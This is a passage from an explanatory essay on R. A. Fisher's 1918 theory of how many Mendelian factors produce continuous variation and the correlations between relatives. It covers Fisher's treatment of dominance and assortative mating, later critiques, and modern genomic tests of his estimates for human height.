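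A rare allele with a large effect can distort the tails of a distribution while adding little to its variance. Suppose one person in 500 has an allele that reduces height by ten inches, in a population whose heights would otherwise follow a normal curve with a variance of 6.25 square inches. The allele increases the variance by only about 3 per cent but raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 3.5.

If factors are not independent, their variances do not simply add. Two factors whose alleles for tallness are always inherited together behave like one factor with twice the effect. In the worked example, this would give three classes instead of five and a variance of 2 instead of 1. If the allele for tallness at one factor always came with the allele for shortness at the other, the effects would cancel and the variance would be zero.

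Weak associations matter too, because there are so many pairs of factors. A hundred factors form 4,950 pairs, and an average correlation of just 0.01 between their effects would nearly double the total variance. Assortative mating, which Fisher dealt with later in the paper, creates such positive associations. Selection also creates associations. Turelli explains that most forms of selection keep the hereditary part of a character from following an exactly normal curve in the population, no matter how many factors contribute. The usual predictions of how selection changes a population's average assume a normal curve, but they remain fairly accurate in many models even when selection is strong.

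Additivity can fail because effects multiply. If ten equal factors caused the difference in flower length between East's two tobacco species, and each allele for longer flowers increased the length by the same percentage, the increase would be about 7 per cent per allele. One more of these alleles would add about 1.5 mm to the shortest flowers and over 5 mm to the longest. The distribution in millimetres would have a long upper tail, but the alleles' effects on the logarithm of length would add, and the logarithms could follow a normal curve. Moran and Smith note that a suitable change of scale can bring a distribution closer to normal.

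Changing the scale doesn't help when the effect of one factor depends on which alleles are present at another. In Nilsson-Ehle's wheat, for example, any one dominant allele was enough to make the grain red, so each additional factor makes white plants rarer and the distribution less like a bell-shaped curve. Fisher called such interactions epistacy (now epistasis) and thought their statistical effects resembled those of dominance. He included them in his general theory but, as Charlesworth and Edwards observe, mostly ignored them in practice.

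## Fisher's correlations between relatives

Many theories of heredity could account for a bell-shaped curve of heights, but the correlations between relatives were harder to match. The correlations in height between parents and children and between siblings were both above one-half, whereas Pearson's Mendelian model of 1904 gave only one-third for parents and children and five-twelfths for siblings. Fisher started with a single factor in a population that mates at random, and worked out how much of the variance due to that factor two relatives share.

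### A straight line through three genotypes

A parent passes on only one allele from each pair. An *Aa* father can give his child an *A*, but the child's other allele comes from the mother. Fisher therefore divided the effect of each genotype into a part due to its two alleles separately and a part that depends on how they are paired.

Fisher separated additive effects from dominance by fitting a straight line to the measurements of the three genotypes, plotted against their number of *A* alleles. The measurements are −*a*, *d* and *a* for none, one and two alleles. If there is dominance, these points do not lie on a straight line, so Fisher chose the line that minimizes the average squared gap, with each genotype weighted by its frequency. The height of the line at each genotype is that genotype's additive value, and the remaining gap is its dominance deviation.

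The slope of the line is the average effect of having one more *A*. If *A* makes up a proportion *p* of the alleles and the alternative allele makes up *q*, then under random mating:

slope = *a* + (*q* − *p*)*d*

V_A = 2*pq* × slope²

V_D = (2*pqd*)²

V_A is the variance of the additive values and V_D is the variance of the dominance deviations. They add up to the factor's total variance because deviations from a best-fitting line are uncorrelated with the values on it. Fisher summed each over all the factors and wrote the total of V_A as τ² and the total of V_D as ε².

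The slope depends on the allele frequencies in the population as well as on the factor. Suppose *A* is completely dominant, with *a* and *d* both equal to one inch. If half the alleles are *A*, the slope is one inch. If nine-tenths are *A*, the slope drops to 0.2 inches, because nearly everyone already has at least one *A* and a second makes no difference. V_A is then only 0.007, against 0.032 for V_D. If one-tenth are *A*, V_D is still 0.032 but V_A rises to 0.583. A large additive variance therefore does not prove that dominance is weak or absent.

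### Parents and children

Moran and Smith explain Fisher's result with an argument that is shorter than his and comes from later geneticists. For any one factor, a person's measurement is the sum of the effect of one allele, the effect of the other, and the dominance deviation of the pair. The variance of each allele's effect is V_A/2. A parent and child share exactly one allele by descent. Under random mating, their other alleles come from unrelated people, so the covariance between the additive values of parent and child is V_A/2.

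The dominance deviations contribute nothing. In the example where half the alleles are *A*, the deviations are −½ inch for *AA*, +½ for *Aa* and −½ for *aa*. A child who receives *A* from the father is equally likely to be *AA* or *Aa*, so the child's expected deviation is zero. A child who receives the other allele is equally likely to be *Aa* or *aa*, and the expected deviation is again zero. Knowing what the father passed on therefore gives no information about whether the child will fall above or below the line. The same holds for any allele proportions, because the best-fitting line always balances the deviations in this way. The result is:

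correlation between parent and child = ½V_A ÷ total variance

### Why siblings also share dominance

Full siblings have an even chance of inheriting the same one of their father's two alleles, and likewise for their mother's. They therefore share two alleles by descent in a quarter of cases, one in half, and none in a quarter. On average they share one, as a parent and child do, which contributes V_A/2 to their covariance.

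In the quarter of cases where they share both alleles, siblings have the same genotype and so the same dominance deviation. In the other cases their deviations are uncorrelated, for the reason that applied to parent and child. Siblings therefore have a quarter of V_D in common as well:

correlation between siblings = (½V_A + ¼V_D) ÷ total variance

Fisher stressed that this quarter does not depend on how many factors there are, how large their effects are, how strong the dominance is or how common each allele is. He showed that it also holds for factors with more than two alleles. Other relatives share smaller amounts:

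| Relatives | Share of V_A | Share of V_D |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1/2 | 0 |
| Siblings | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Grandparent and grandchild | 1/4 | 0 |
| Uncle and nephew | 1/4 | 0 |
| Double first cousins | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 0 |

Double first cousins are the children of two siblings who married two siblings from another family. They can inherit the same pair of alleles, one from each family, so they share a little of the dominance variance. Ordinary first cousins share none of it because they are related through only one parent each.

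### Separating dominance from environment

Fisher's two formulas show that chance differences in environment lower the parent–child and sibling correlations equally, but dominance lowers the sibling correlation only half as much as the parent–child correlation. Yule had concluded in 1906 that dominance and the environment lower the correlations in the same way.

The difference between the two correlations is therefore a quarter of the dominance variance's share of the total. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 between parents and children and 0.42 between siblings. Four times the difference gives 8 per cent for dominance, and twice the parental correlation gives 80 per cent for V_A. The remaining 12 per cent is environmental. Each source of variance can be estimated because different sources contribute differently to the resemblance between different kinds of relatives. Walsh, Visscher and Lynch,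 in a textbook chapter, trace this general principle to Fisher's paper and a 1921 paper by Sewall Wright.

Observers generally found a higher correlation between siblings than between parents and children, and Fisher thought this was evidence for many Mendelian factors. His theory predicts the difference, but siblings also grow up in the same home at nearly the same time, which could produce it too.

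### Assortative mating

Under random mating, neither formula can give a correlation above one-half. To explain the figures for height, Fisher had to allow for the resemblance between husbands and wives.

Fisher looked for the state in which assortative mating no longer changes the population. For one factor, only two kinds of couple change the proportions of the genotypes. An *AA* and an *aa* parent have only heterozygous children, while half the children of two heterozygotes are homozygous. These effects cancel when couples of two heterozygotes are twice as common as couples of *AA* and *aa*. If many factors affect height, the genotypes of each factor are then in almost the same proportions as under random mating.

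The larger change is in how alleles of different factors combine. A person who has an allele for tallness of one factor becomes slightly more likely to have alleles for tallness of other factors, and these weak associations together raise the variance considerably. *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* (Young, 2023) gives the modern form of the result, in which the additive variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between spouses' additive values, and comes close to this level within a few generations.

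With assortative mating, the formula for parents and children becomes:

parental correlation = ½*c*₁*c*₂(1 + *M*)

*M* is the correlation between spouses' measurements. The constant *c*₁ is the genetic share of the total variance, meaning the fraction that would remain if everyone had the same environment. The constant *c*₂ is the additive share of that genetic variance, including the increase from assortative mating.

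The formula comes from calculating the expected height of a child whose father is *t* inches taller than average. Part of the father's extra height is due to his environment and part to dominance, so his additive value is on average only *c*₁*c*₂*t* above the mean. If people choose partners by height, his wife is on average *Mt* inches taller than the average woman, and her additive value is on average *c*₁*c*₂*Mt* above the mean. Their children's expected height above the mean is the average of these two values, ½*c*₁*c*₂(1 + *M*)*t*. When *M* is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

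### The ancestral law as a consequence

Fisher's reasoning also implies that, under random mating, the correlation with an ancestor halves with each further generation. If a man's additive value for height is one inch above average, his children's will be half an inch above on average, and his grandchildren's a quarter of an inch. Dominance and environment weaken the link between the man's visible height and his additive value, but by the same amount however many generations follow.

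Assortative mating slows the decline, because the descendants' spouses also tend to have high additive values. Each generation then multiplies the correlation by (1 + *r*)/2 instead of one-half. Fisher identified this constant ratio with the law of ancestral heredity and called the law "a necessary consequence of the factorial mode of inheritance".

Yule pointed out in 1902 that grandparents can improve a prediction made from the parents' appearance, and the same model gives the size of each relative's contribution. If mating is random and V_A is 80 per cent of the variance in height, the best prediction from two parents and four grandparents rises by about 0.35 inches for each extra inch in one parent and about 0.06 inches for each extra inch in one grandparent. If V_A were 100 per cent, the parents' heights would reveal their additive values exactly, and the grandparents' heights would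 add nothing to the prediction.

In Fisher's model, more distant ancestors contribute less because of segregation. How much less depends on the character and the population, so there is no reason to expect Galton's fixed fractions.

### The measurements of Pearson and Lee

Fisher took his figures from the biometricians. Pearson and his colleague Alice Lee had analysed stature, arm span and forearm length in families, and published the results in *Biometrika* as *On the Laws of Inheritance in Man*. They reported four correlations between parents and offspring for each measurement. The four correlations for each measurement agreed within their probable errors, which Pearson and Lee regarded with "extreme satisfaction".

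Pearson and Lee had found the differences between the sexes insignificant, so Fisher ignored them and took weighted averages. The last three rows below are his calculations:

| | Stature | Arm span | Forearm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 0.2804 | 0.1989 | 0.1977 |
| Parents and children | 0.5066 | 0.4541 | 0.4180 |
| Siblings | 0.5433 | 0.5351 | 0.4619 |
| *c*₁*c*₂ | 0.7913 | 0.7575 | 0.6980 |
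| *c*₁, estimated from siblings | 1.031 | 1.155 | 0.957 |
| Sibling correlation predicted if *c*₁ = 1 | 0.5356 | 0.4964 | 0.4726 |

For stature, the formula gives *c*₁*c*₂ = 2 × 0.5066 ÷ 1.2804 = 0.7913, so about 79 per cent of the variance is additive. Fisher could not tell from the parental correlation whether the other 21 per cent came from dominance or from the environment, so he turned to the correlation between siblings.

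The sibling correlation implied that *c*₁ was 1.031, but *c*₁ cannot exceed 1 because the genetic variance cannot exceed the total variance. Fisher set it equal to 1, which assigns the whole 21 per cent to dominance and none to the environment. The predicted sibling correlation is then 0.5356, which is 0.0077 below the observed value, and the difference has a standard error of 0.018. If the environment had caused the whole 21 per cent, with no dominance, the prediction would have been about 0.48, roughly three standard errors too low. On Fisher's assumptions, the data therefore favoured dominance.

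Fisher also calculated how fast ancestral correlations should decline with each generation. For stature, *r* is 0.7913 × 0.2804, or 0.2219, which makes the ratio between generations 0.61. The ratios for span and forearm were 0.58 and 0.57. Observers had found 0.62 for human eye colour and 0.66 for the coat colour of horses, and Fisher considered the agreement very satisfactory. It was loose support at best, because he had no correlations between grandparents and grandchildren for height and was comparing different characters, in one case from a different species.

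### How Fisher divided the variance in height

Fisher divided the variance in stature into the additive variance that the same alleles would produce under random mating (62 per cent), dominance variance (21 per cent), and the extra variance due to assortative mating (17 per cent). This left nothing for other causes, and he wrote that, on this hypothesis, non-heritable causes were very unlikely to account for as much as 5 per cent.

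The same figures explain why brothers and sisters differ so much, which Galton's equation had left open. Siblings share half of the random-mating additive variance and a quarter of the dominance variance, so the remaining half and three-quarters appear as differences within families. These make up 31 and 15 per cent of the total variance, or 46 per cent together. Assortative mating hardly changes this amount, because it hardly changes the proportion of heterozygous parents. Fisher rejected the environment as the main explanation for sibling differences partly because identical twins in Galton's data differed far less than other siblings.

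Fisher's solution differed somewhat from Yule's. Yule had raised Pearson's correlations by weakening dominance, but in Fisher's analysis dominance remained strong. It accounted for about a quarter of the genetic variance that would exist under random mating, compared with a third in Pearson's model. If the same population had mated at random, its parental correlation would have been about 0.37, not far above Pearson's one-third. Assortative mating therefore caused most of the rise to 0.51.

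The dominance share depends on how common the alleles are as well as on the degree of dominance, so heterozygotes can lie close to the dominant homozygote even when the share is one-quarter. Fisher assumed that dominant alleles were as likely to be common as rare, and found that dominance for stature would then have to be at least four-fifths complete. He admitted that almost nothing was known about the real frequencies.

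### Large errors and an impossible value

Fisher's estimate of *c*₁ had a standard error of 0.072, mainly because the calculation multiplies the sibling correlation, and any error in it, by four. A value two standard errors below the estimate for stature is about 0.89, which would leave 11 per cent for the environment. To argue that the environment mattered little, Fisher relied on the average of the estimates for stature, span and forearm length, which was 1.048. But these measurements are closely correlated, so they do not provide three independent tests.

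The value of 1.155 for arm span is impossible if taken literally, and it is more than two standard errors above 1. The observed correlation between siblings was 0.5351, well above the predicted 0.4964. Fisher suggested that interactions between factors or the small terms he had neglected might be responsible, but he thought it more likely that he had wrongly assumed that people choose their partners by arm span.

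Another possibility is that siblings resemble each other partly because they grow up together. Moran and Smith point out that Fisher tacitly treated environmental effects as independent of a person's genotype and uncorrelated among relatives. A small departure from these assumptions would change his results considerably. If a shared home added 0.04 to the sibling correlation for stature but nothing to the parent–child correlation, the estimate of *c*₁ would fall from 1.03 to 0.87, so 13 per cent of the variance would be environmental and only 8 per cent due to dominance.

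### Why spouses resemble each other

The division of the variance also depended on what causes the correlation between spouses. Fisher's main calculation assumed that people match on the visible measurement itself. But spouses also resemble each other in forearm length, which hardly anyone can be using to choose a partner. Pearson had suggested that genetically similar couples might have more children. Or people might choose partners by other features that the same factors affect.

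Fisher therefore repeated the calculation on the assumption that spouses primarily resemble each other in their additive values, and that the environment and dominance partly hide this resemblance. For stature, *c*₁ fell to 0.8796. He did not print a full division of the variance for this case, but it follows from his constants:

| Source of variance in stature | Spouses match on height | Spouses match on additive value |
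|---|---|---|
| Additive, as under random mating | 62% | 45% |
| Extra variance from assortative mating | 17% | 28% |
| Dominance | 21% | 15% |
| Not heritable | none | 12% |

The value for arm span became 1.033, still above 1 but well within the error. Fisher took this as evidence that spouses do not match on span directly. He then tried a mixture of the two explanations, using Pearson and Lee's estimates of how much direct choice there was for each measurement. The average *c*₁ was then 0.982, which left just under 2 per cent for non-heritable causes. In his summary he wrote that there was "little or no indication of non-genetic causes" and invited close scrutiny of the point, but his own alternative calculation was a good reason to be less confident.

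Correlations with grandparents could have helped to decide between the two explanations. The correlation between grandparent and grandchild should be 0.31 if spouses match on height and 0.35 if they match on additive value. Fisher's predictions clearly conflicted with published data only for cousins. He expected a correlation of 0.18 or 0.24 for stature, depending on the explanation, but Ethel Elderton, who worked at Pearson's laboratory, had found an average of 0.34 for measured features, reduced to 0.27 after an adjustment. Fisher replied that cousins could not inherit a closer resemblance than uncles and nephews, for whom his only figure was 0.265, from eye colour. He called for accurate measurements of whole sets of cousins, collected without selection.

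### Moran and Smith's commentary

Fisher's paper was hard to follow even for specialists. In their 1966 line-by-line commentary, Moran and Smith confirm most of his algebra, correct many misprints and supply missing steps. They praise him for treating dominance, multiple alleles, interactions and assortative mating in a single paper, but find several gaps.

The first concerns mating. Fisher assumed that spouses' heights follow a two-dimensional normal curve and that everyone has the same chance of becoming a parent, whatever their genotype. Moran and Smith call the model "rather a special one, though very ingenious". In a real population, very tall or very short people might have trouble finding partners, in which case the parents would differ from the population as a whole. Young notes that James Crow and Joseph Felsenstein later derived part of the result, the increase in genetic variance,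 without assuming any particular way of choosing partners, provided that the population has reached equilibrium.

Fisher's treatment of linkage, the tendency of factors on the same chromosome to be inherited together, was also incomplete. He found that the population had the same statistical properties whether two factors were inherited independently or never separated, and inferred that linkage makes no difference. But most linked factors separate some of the time, and Moran and Smith show that such a population is not simply a mixture of the two extremes. They prove that no degree of linkage affects the correlation between parent and child, but consider it only plausible that the same is true of siblings. *Errata in Moran and Smith’s (1966) Commentary on R. A. Fisher’s Paper* (2013) calls the commentary an invaluable guide, but finds Fisher's argument about linkage unclear even with its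 help.

Fisher also left out sex-linked factors, which lie on the X chromosome. A son receives his only X chromosome from his mother, so these factors would make sons resemble their mothers more than their fathers. Pearson and Lee's parental correlations differed little by sex, which suggests that the omission mattered little for their three measurements.

Two of Moran and Smith's numerical criticisms seem to be mistaken. They could not see where Fisher's standard error of 0.072 came from, and suspected that he had calculated it from the scatter of his three values of *c*₁. But it can be recovered from the standard errors he gave for the correlations, 0.016 for siblings and 0.0115 for parents and children. Fisher also said that both parents' heights together account for 40.1 per cent of the variance in children's heights, which Moran and Smith changed to 39.56 per cent. Their calculation,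 0.5066 ÷ 1.2804, gives the slope for predicting a child's height from the sum of the parents' heights. The share of the variance is 2 × 0.5066² ÷ 1.2804, or 40.1 per cent.

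## Testing Fisher's assumptions after 1918

Fisher's principle that many Mendelian factors can produce both continuous variation and the resemblance between relatives has held up well since 1918, but some of his numbers have not, such as the 21 per cent of the variance in height that he assigned to dominance.

### Blending, segregation and the loss of variance

Bennett (1983), in *Natural selection, heredity and eugenics*, reports that before 1930 Fisher exchanged very few letters on selection and heredity with anyone except Leonard Darwin, Charles Darwin's son. More readers wrote to Fisher after he published *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* in 1930.

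In "The Nature of Inheritance", the first chapter of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, Fisher worked out what would happen if children were a true blend of their parents. Let *x* and *y* be the heritable parts of the two parents' deviations from the average. A blended child deviates by (*x* + *y*)/2, and the square of this is (*x*² + 2*xy* + *y*²)/4. Under random mating *xy* averages zero, while *x*² and *y*² each average *V*, the heritable variance of the parents' generation. The variance among the children is therefore *V*/2.

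Under blending inheritance, if the correlation between mates is *r*, a fraction ½(1 + *r*) of the variance remains after each generation. Even if mates were as alike as parent and child, with a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the variance would disappear each generation. Under random mating, a population whose heritable variance in height was 6.25 square inches would have about 3.1 after one generation and 0.006 after ten. By then nearly everyone would be within a quarter inch of the average.

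Populations remain variable, so blending inheritance would require new variation to replace half of the total in every generation. Less than a thousandth of the variance could be ten generations old, and almost every individual would have to be a mutant in many characters. Fisher thought this explained why Charles Darwin looked so hard for causes of new variation, especially the changed conditions and extra food of domestic animals and plants. Darwin saw a difficulty with his own answer, because wheat, cattle and sheep were still among the most variable domestic species, although their food could not have kept increasing since they were first domesticated.

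With segregation, the variance does not tend to shrink this way. Hardy and Weinberg had proved that random mating keeps the genotypes in constant proportions as long as the allele proportions stay the same. Chance alters the allele proportions slightly, because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Fisher calculated that in a population of *n* breeding individuals, chance alone would take 1.4*n* generations to halve the variance. For a million individuals that is 1.4 million generations, compared with one generation under blending.

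An example with a single factor shows where the variance comes from. If *AA*, *Aa* and *aa* measure 1, 0 and −1, and the two alleles are equally common, the variance is ½. Averaging the parents reduces it to ¼, exactly as blending would. But a heterozygous parent passes on *A* to some children and *a* to others, which moves each child half a unit up or down and adds ¼ to the variance within the family. Half of all parents are heterozygous, so two parents add ¼ on average, which restores the total to ½.

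This argument works just as well for one factor as for many. It does explain why gradual selection needs particulate inheritance, because under blending, selection would have to act on a useful variation almost as soon as it appeared. Punnett, who had refereed the 1918 paper, was unimpressed by the book. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was more favourable, although he suspected that some of its less mathematical arguments might fail if stated mathematically. In *Mathematical Darwinism*, he expected that any discussion of gradual evolution in the next generation that was worth keeping would develop, discuss or perhaps refute what Fisher had written.

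### When the normal approximation holds

Geneticists now call Fisher's assumption of very many, very small factors the infinitesimal model, but they use the name for several different things, and Turelli separates three approximations. The first assumes only that the factors are numerous and individually weak. The second adds that the descendants of given parents follow a normal distribution, and the third adds that the whole population does.

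Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2017), in *The infinitesimal model*, proved when the second follows from the first. In their version, the genetic part of a child's measurement is normally distributed around the average of the parents' genetic values, with a variance that does not depend on the parents' heights. Galton was "certainly astonished" to see this pattern in his sweet peas, where the offspring of small seeds varied as much as those of large ones, and wrote that he could not imagine how to solve the problem otherwise.

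The proof depends on how little a person's measurement reveals about any one factor. Barton and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which each individual carries one allele of each of *M* factors, and every allele is equally likely to raise or lower the measurement by the same small amount. Suppose an individual has *k* more raising alleles than lowering ones. The chance that a particular factor has its raising allele is then ½(1 + *k*/*M*). The standard deviation of *k* is √*M*, so the chances for an individual two standard deviations above the average are easy to calculate:

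| Number of factors | Chance of a raising allele at a given factor | Variance each factor still contributes among such individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 99.96% |

A breeder who used only such individuals as parents would raise the average by two standard deviations in one generation but would hardly change the allele proportions at any one factor. Because these parents all have the same value, their offspring would at first have only about half the variance of the original population. A few generations of random mating would restore most of the lost variance, because the alleles would still be there. The new average would persist if the breeder stopped selecting, which settles the old question of whether regression undoes selection. Offspring fall short of their selected parents because part of the parents' superiority was not heritable, but later generations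 do not drift back towards the old average.

The theorem covers additive factors that are inherited independently and whose individual effects have an upper limit. After *t* generations, the distribution within any family differs from a normal curve by no more than a constant times *t*/√*M*. This holds under selection and for any pattern of mating, because the proof takes the whole pedigree and all the ancestors' measurements as given. In some of the simulations, the error shrank faster, in proportion to 1/*M*.

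The constant becomes large if a family has little segregation left, as after close inbreeding, or if one of the ancestors was extreme. In the example above, an individual with every raising allele has *k* equal to *M*, so we can infer the whole genotype from the measurement. Two such parents would have genetically identical children. The approximation is therefore most accurate for ordinary individuals and least accurate for those near the limits of what the factors can produce.

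A normal distribution within families does not guarantee one in the population. If selection favours both the tallest and the shortest, for instance, the distribution of heights in the population can have two peaks even though each family follows a normal curve. Fisher assumed normality for the population as well in his calculations on assortative mating, and the theorem does not justify that assumption when there is selection.

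Interactions between factors can also make the approximation fail. For example, a character that is the square of a normally distributed additive quantity cannot itself be normal. Barton and colleagues show that the variance within families remains predictable under some weaker interactions, although the children's average may no longer be the midpoint of their parents' values. They left dominance, which Fisher had included in 1918, for later work. Barton, Etheridge and Véber extended the result to dominance in *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2023).

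The infinitesimal model assumes infinitely many genes, which no species has, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* calls it practical but "biologically unrealistic". Long selection experiments give some idea of how much this matters. According to Barton and colleagues, a 1990 survey compared the response to selection after fifty generations with the response after one, and found the ratio somewhat lower than the model predicts. For fruit flies, either a few alleles of large effect or linkage between genes could explain the shortfall.

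### Counting the factors for height

Fisher could not count the factors that affect height, but geneticists can now look for them directly in DNA. In a genome-wide association study, they examine hundreds of thousands of places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, and test whether people with more copies of one variant are taller on average. With so many tests, some variants will seem to matter by chance, so geneticists usually accept an association only if the probability of a result at least that strong would be below 5 in 100 million if the variant had no association with height.

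*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies of about 5.4 million people and tested nearly 1.4 million variants. It found 12,111 variants independently associated with height, in 7,209 separate segments that together cover about 21 per cent of the genome. The variants clustered near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth, as one would expect if many of the associations reflect real effects on the skeleton.

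To check the results, Yengo and colleagues estimated the effects again in 49,160 Estonians. That sample was too small to confirm the effects individually, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. In people of European ancestry, the 12,111 variants accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in height. If the variants had equal effects and the two alleles of each were equally common, each extra copy of a height-raising allele would add about a fiftieth of an inch. Real effects vary, but this is close to Fisher's requirement that each factor's contribution be negligible.

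The figure of 12,111 counts associated variants, not genes. An associated variant may only lie near the one that affects growth, and several variants can act through the same gene. Yengo and colleagues found 25 associations close together around one gene, *ACAN*, and concluded that they most likely had several separate causes. The study mostly did not cover rare variants. The map is nearly complete only in that its 7,209 segments contain almost all of the variance that common variants can explain in people of European ancestry.

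In other populations, the same variants explained only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variance. Three-quarters of the participants had mainly European ancestry, and variants that mark a segment of DNA well in Europeans may mark it poorly in other groups. The variants' effects were fairly similar across groups, so Yengo and colleagues attribute most of the drop in variance explained to differences in allele frequencies and in which variants people tend to inherit together. Fisher had warned that a share of variance is specific to a population and can change when the population changes.

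Twin studies estimate that around 80 per cent of the variance in height is heritable, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. This is twice the share that the 12,111 variants explain.

An allele's average effect in a population may be small because larger effects in different individuals partly cancel. Mackay and Anholt point out that when experimenters put such alleles into a uniform genetic background, the effects are often large and differ from one background to another. Many also depend on sex or environment. Fisher's method can accommodate this variation because it defines an allele's effect as an average over the population, but that makes a large additive variance weak evidence that the underlying biology is additive.

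### Dominance and the shared home

Fisher's estimate of dominance has held up much less well. His 21 per cent depended on the resemblance between siblings, who share their childhood surroundings as well as their alleles. A newer method avoids this problem by comparing people who are not close relatives. Pairs of strangers differ slightly in how many alleles they share and in how often both people have the same two alleles at a factor. If dominance matters, pairs who more often have the same two alleles should be more alike than the number of alleles they share would predict.

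Valentin Hivert and colleagues applied this method in 2021 to about 255,000 unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Across 70 traits, the additive effects of common variants accounted for an average of 21 per cent of the variance, and their dominance effects for only 0.1 per cent. The method misses some of the variance of both kinds, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. Fisher's figures gave about one part of dominance variance to four of additive variance, whereas Hivert's averages give about one to 200.

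Heterozygotes may still lie away from the midpoint, since even a completely dominant allele adds little dominance variance when it is rare. At a frequency of one-tenth, dominance accounts for about 5 per cent of the genetic variance from such an allele, but that is still ten times the share in Hivert's averages. Rare recessive alleles could add some dominance variance that a study of common variants would miss, though they would have to add a great deal to bring the figure near Fisher's.

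A shared childhood can explain how he arrived at such a high value. Let S be the variance due to surroundings that siblings share with each other but not with their parents, such as the food and illnesses of the years in which they grew up. Under random mating, the sibling correlation becomes:

correlation between siblings = (½V_A + ¼V_D + S) ÷ total variance

Fisher assumed that siblings' shared surroundings contributed nothing to the variance (S = 0). He estimated dominance as four times the excess of the sibling correlation over the parent–offspring correlation, so his method also multiplies any effect of shared surroundings by four. If S were 5 per cent of the variance and there were no dominance, his estimate for dominance would be 20 per cent.

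Assortative mating complicates the formula, but the same reasoning applies to Fisher's data on stature. With no dominance, his additive variance predicts a sibling correlation of 0.483, and the observed value was 0.543. Shared surroundings would have to supply the remaining 6 per cent:

| Source of variance in stature | Fisher's division | Division with no dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, as under random mating | 62% | 62% |
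| Extra variance from assortative mating | 17% | 17% |
| Dominance | 21% | none |
| Surroundings shared by siblings only | none | 6% |
| Other environmental causes | none | 15% |

Both divisions fit the correlations that Fisher used, but the second also removes the impossible result for arm span. Under the second, shared surroundings would have to account for about 10 per cent of the variance in span and 6 per cent for the forearm. Each figure is set to whatever value reproduces the sibling correlation, so neither is evidence for the second division. The evidence against Fisher's division comes from comparing strangers, where the effect of a shared home cannot be mistaken for dominance.

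### Assortative mating and the influence of parents

Geneticists can also use siblings to help separate heredity from upbringing by measuring how much DNA each pair shares. Full siblings share half on average, but the proportion varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. This variation arises by chance when eggs and sperm form, so it should be unrelated to how similar the siblings' upbringing was. If pairs who share more DNA are also more alike in height, the slope of that relationship measures the genetic variance. A shared home makes all pairs more alike without affecting the slope.

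Assortative mating makes these results harder to interpret. Young shows that the slope captures only the genetic variance that would exist under random mating. The extra variance due to assortative mating lies between families, so it raises the resemblance of all sibling pairs equally, just as a shared home would. With Fisher's figures for stature, a modern analyst who ignores assortative mating could attribute about 17 per cent of the total variance to upbringing when it is genetic. Fisher may have made the opposite error in 1918 by mistaking an effect of upbringing for a genetic one.

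To correct for this, Young estimated the correlation between the parents' genetic values from their DNA, without assuming that couples match on height itself. The estimated additive share of the variance in height was 70 per cent, with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. Fisher's main calculation had given 79 per cent, and his alternative, which assumed that spouses match on additive value, had given 73 per cent. Neither figure differs from Young's estimate by much more than that standard error, which supports this part of Fisher's analysis.

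Later data do not support Fisher's view that non-heritable causes were unlikely to account for even 5 per cent of the variance in stature. If the additive share is about 70 per cent and dominance is negligible, most of the other 30 per cent is probably environmental, although interactions between factors could contribute. The comparison is imperfect because Young's data came from a different population a century later.

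Fisher also assumed that parents influence their children's height only through the alleles they pass on. But a parent's alleles can affect a child indirectly, for example by influencing how the parent feeds or teaches the child. Geneticists look for these indirect effects by testing whether the alleles a parent did not pass on help predict the child's trait. Assortative mating can produce a false positive here too. If tall people marry each other, the alleles a mother does not pass on are correlated with those the child received from both parents. After allowing for this, Young found no evidence of indirect effects on height, which supports Fisher's assumption.

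Young estimated a correlation of 0.755 between parents' genetic values for educational attainment, far higher than partners matching on schooling alone could produce. People may choose partners by family background or by something more closely related to those genetic values. Young also suspects that the genetic predictor for education partly reflects differences between social or ancestral groups, which would make the correlation misleading.

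A close fit to Fisher's formulas does not show that genes are responsible for the resemblance between relatives. Young cites the economic historian Greg Clark, who found that the formulas closely match the correlations in social status between English relatives from 1600 to 2022. Clark's data do not rule out that parents passed on status through money, schooling and connections as well as through genes.

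## Whether the dispute was reconciled or won

Fisher later called the quarrel "one of the most needless controversies in the history of science". His 1918 paper is the best evidence for that view. If Mendelian factors produce the correlations that the biometricians measured, the two schools had been studying the same process by different methods. Others had proposed similar ideas well before 1918. Bateson and Saunders suggested in 1902 that four or five factors could produce a nearly smooth curve, and Yule argued in the same year that Mendel's laws were consistent with ancestral heredity. Shan notes that Hugh Richardson had made a similar suggestion in *Nature* a few weeks before Yule. Richardson thought that Galton's and Mendel's ideas might both be true, as Boyle's and Charles's laws are both true of gases.

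In 1985 the philosopher David Hull was harsher, calling the dozen or so years of haggling over an apparent conflict between Mendelian genetics and evolutionary theory an "inexplicable embarrassment".

Calling the dispute either reconciled or won leaves out how little evidence there was at the time. Pearson's Mendelian model of 1904 did not match the measured correlations, and the models of Pearson and Yule left out assortative mating, which was needed to explain the figures for height. Nilsson-Ehle did not publish his wheat crosses until 1909. The bitterness was needless, but much of the doubt was justified, and a careful biologist in 1905 could reasonably question whether Mendel's rules governed human height.

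### Personalities and social interests

Historians were slow to take an interest in the controversy. According to Shan, two histories of genetics published in 1965, by Alfred Sturtevant and L. C. Dunn, do not mention it. Historians who studied it in the 1970s mostly agreed with Fisher that the two approaches were compatible, so they looked for what had kept the participants from seeing this.

Provine, in *The Origins of Theoretical Population Genetics* (1971, reissued in 2001), concentrated on the clashes between strong personalities, alongside the scientific arguments. The quarrels began years before anyone in Britain was discussing Mendel. They included the exchange over florists' flowers and a struggle over the Royal Society's Evolution Committee, which Pearson and Weldon eventually left to Bateson. By 1900 Bateson was the champion of evolution by jumps, so when he took up Mendel's theory,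 gradualists assumed that it required jumps too. Their resistance convinced Bateson that they were on the wrong track. The dispute became much less heated after Weldon died, as one would expect if personal animosity had sustained it.

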